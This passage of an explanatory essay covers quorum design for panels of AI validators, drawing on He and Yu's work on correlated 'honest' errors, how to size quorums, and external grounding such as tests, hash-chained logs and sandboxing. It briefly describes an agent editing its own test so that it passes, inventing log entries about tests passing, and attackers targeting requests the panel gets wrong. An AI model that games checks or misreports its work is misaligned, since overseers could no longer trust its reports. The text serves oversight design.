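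Both studies used models much smaller than the best available in 2026, so their failure rates may not apply to stronger models. The task also had no correct answer. In a task that has one, the filter could remove the correct answer. Suppose two of seven agents correctly estimate a length as 20 metres, while the other five share a fault and answer 23. Removing the two lowest and two highest values discards both correct answers and leaves three answers of 23.

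### Validators that follow the rules and are still wrong

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) extends Byzantine theory to this kind of failure. In its example, an operator asks to give a read-only software account permission to change a live system. Several AI validators examine the same request and evidence. Each identifies itself correctly, answers on time and votes once. Enough of them approve the change to reach a quorum, the number of approvals the system requires, even though the change breaks a rule that keeps two parts of the system separate.

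He and Yu call these validators honest because they follow the protocol, even though their judgement is wrong. He and Yu prove four results about such votes.

Agreement does not imply that the approved action is valid. The proof constructs a case with no Byzantine participants in which a quorum of validators approves an invalid action. Every signature is genuine, no validator votes twice and all of them record the same decision, so the protocol's guarantees all hold.

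Counting votes gives no guarantee either, unless something limits how often validators are wrong together. Whatever votes the system would accept for a valid action, honest validators could mistakenly cast the same votes for an invalid one, and a rule that considers only the votes has to treat both cases alike. Raising the quorum doesn't help, because without such a limit even a unanimous panel could be wrong every time.

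Using copies of one model also sets a minimum failure rate. If a panel has enough copies to fill a quorum, and all of them wrongly approve the same invalid request 0.5 percent of the time, the system approves that request at least that often, and adding more copies cannot lower the rate. The common-cause term β*Q* sets the same kind of minimum for cars. A designer could keep the number of copies below a quorum, but different models might still make the same mistake.

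A guarantee therefore has to assume some form of external grounding. He and Yu list four forms: a deterministic test of validity, a trusted verifier, independently justified evidence, or a limit on joint error. The last relies on earlier requests for which somebody established the right answer, and provides no evidence about the request under review.

He and Yu's proofs are short, and the conclusions are close to what Lamport and colleagues conceded when they declined to define a bad plan. He and Yu's more practical contribution is a way to set the quorum that allows for joint error.

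### How many approvals to require

Let *N* be the number of validators, *f* the most that may be Byzantine, and *q* the quorum. Let *e* be the most honest validators that will wrongly approve the same invalid action, and *u* the most whose votes will be unusable when the action is valid, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. He and Yu derive three conditions:

q > f + e

2q − N > f

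q ≤ N − f − u

The first condition prevents the Byzantine and mistaken validators from forming a quorum together. The second prevents two conflicting decisions. Any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *N* validators, so if that number exceeds *f*, at least one shared validator is honest and would not have signed both. The third ensures that a valid action can still pass when the Byzantine validators refuse to vote.

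Take ten validators, of which one may be Byzantine and two may cast unusable votes. The second condition requires a quorum of at least 6, and the third allows at most 7. The number of wrong approvals then determines what is possible:

| Honest but wrong approvals, up to | Quorum needed to block an invalid action | Workable quorums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 or 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 |
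| 6 | 8 | None |
| 7 | 9 | None |

With up to seven wrong approvals, a safe quorum would be nine votes, but a valid action could be sure of only seven. Adding two validators that never make the same mistake would solve this, because a quorum of nine out of twelve meets all three conditions. If the two are copies that do make the same mistake, the safe quorum rises to eleven and the number of dependable votes to nine, so the gap stays at two votes however many copies are added.

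A designer could instead treat every mistaken validator as Byzantine and use the classical formula. One Byzantine validator and four wrong approvals would then require 3 × 5 + 1, or 16 validators. Nine validators are enough to meet He and Yu's three conditions, with two unusable votes and a quorum of six. Fewer are needed because an honest validator that makes a mistake still signs only one decision.

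### Estimating how many will be wrong together

*e* cannot be known with certainty, so He and Yu define it as a limit that holds with a chosen probability. To estimate it, engineers would give the whole panel invalid requests and count the wrong approvals for each request. They would then choose a limit that the counts rarely exceed and raise it to allow for sampling error. A similar test with valid requests gives *u*.

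Engineers need very large tests to show that joint failures are rare. If none of 500 invalid requests receives more than four wrong approvals, the engineers can be 95 percent confident only that this happens less than about 0.6 percent of the time. Showing that it happens less than once in a million requests would take about three million invalid requests.

It would be easier to measure how strongly each pair of validators is correlated, but this does not determine *e*. Here are two invented panels, each with nine honest validators and one Byzantine one. The table shows how often different numbers of honest validators wrongly approve an invalid request:

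| Honest validators that wrongly approve | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% |
| One, chosen at random | – | 15% |
| Four, chosen at random | 6% | – |
| All nine | – | 1% |

In both panels, each honest validator is wrong 2.7 percent of the time, and any two are wrong together 1 percent of the time. This gives a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, similar to the averages measured for real panels of models. With a quorum of six, Panel A never approves an invalid request, because at most four honest validators are wrong at once and the Byzantine validator adds only a fifth vote. Panel B approves 1 percent of invalid requests, and would do so even under a unanimity rule.

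*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal by He and Yu, used pairwise correlations to choose a panel. He and Yu warn in their later paper that these correlations do not determine how often a whole quorum fails.

The estimate also depends on who chooses the requests. Panel B fails on 1 percent of invalid requests on average. If an attacker discovers what the requests it fails on have in common and submits only that kind, the panel could fail every time. He and Yu acknowledge this and say the limit would then have to hold for every request the attacker could choose. A random sample cannot establish that it does. In their worked example, they estimate how often a randomly drawn request exceeds the limit, and they accept a rate of 5 percent.

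An update to one of the models can also make the estimate out of date. He and Yu suggest that estimates should typically expire after 30 days, and immediately if a model, tool or data source changes.

Calibration requires known answers too, and these are easiest to get when a program can check validity. But engineers could often run that program on the live request and rely less on the vote. A panel is most useful when no such program exists or the program is too slow, and then the known answers may have to come from human experts, who can also be wrong.

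He and Yu have not tested the framework on real validators. The panels in their worked example are hypothetical, and the rest of their evaluation is a plan.

### What counts as outside evidence

A lidar return best fits independently justified evidence, one of He and Yu's four forms of grounding, because the laser pulse reflects off a surface whether or not another car has reported one there. But a return shows only that something reflected light at a certain distance. Software still has to decide whether the object was a pedestrian, and a stray reflection or a deliberate attack can produce a false point.

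A lidar return is also weaker evidence for other cars than for the car that recorded it, because cars that receive the measurement by broadcast have to trust the sender or check the spot themselves. A camera on a traffic light is closer to a trusted verifier, if it is correctly aligned.

AI validators usually lack the separate measurements that cars make. The protocol by He and Yu requires all validators to judge the same package of evidence. This ensures that they all vote on the same request, but an outdated record in the package can mislead all of them. He and Yu warn that shared evidence can matter more than differences between the models.

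For a software agent, running a test comes closest to a deterministic check. In the example of the read-only account, a program could apply the new permissions to an isolated copy of the system and try to write to the protected part. If the attempt succeeded, the change would be invalid no matter how many validators had approved it. But the test would not cover a second protected area that its author forgot. The agent must also be unable to edit the test, because otherwise it could make the test pass.

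Logs can help check a different kind of claim, such as an agent's statement that it ran the tests and they passed. The system that executes the agent's commands would write the log, so the agent could not simply invent an entry. Each entry could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so that anyone with a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint could detect whether earlier entries had since been changed. Like a car's signature, these fingerprints protect the record but don't show that the recorded action was right. For example, a log could accurately record that a test passed even though the test's expected answer was wrong.

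Measured outcomes come closest to what people care about, such as whether a payment arrived or a service kept running after an update. They can expose a mistake that every validator and every test missed. Their main drawback is that they are available only after the action, which is too late if it cannot be undone. Engineers can reduce this problem by applying a change to a small part of the system first. He and Yu describe a related system that runs an action in a sandbox and holds back its external effects until enough validators approve. Engineers could also measure the action's results during that wait. Some outcomes are ambiguous, since a service can fail for reasons unrelated to the update.

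If a test result counts as one vote among ten, nine mistaken validators can outvote it. If the test can veto an action, and it detects nine in ten of the invalid requests that all nine honest validators approve, Panel B's failure rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The test's detection rate for those requests could be lower than its detection rate for invalid requests in general. For example, if a model underlying one of the validators also wrote the test, the test might contain the same misunderstanding and miss those requests.
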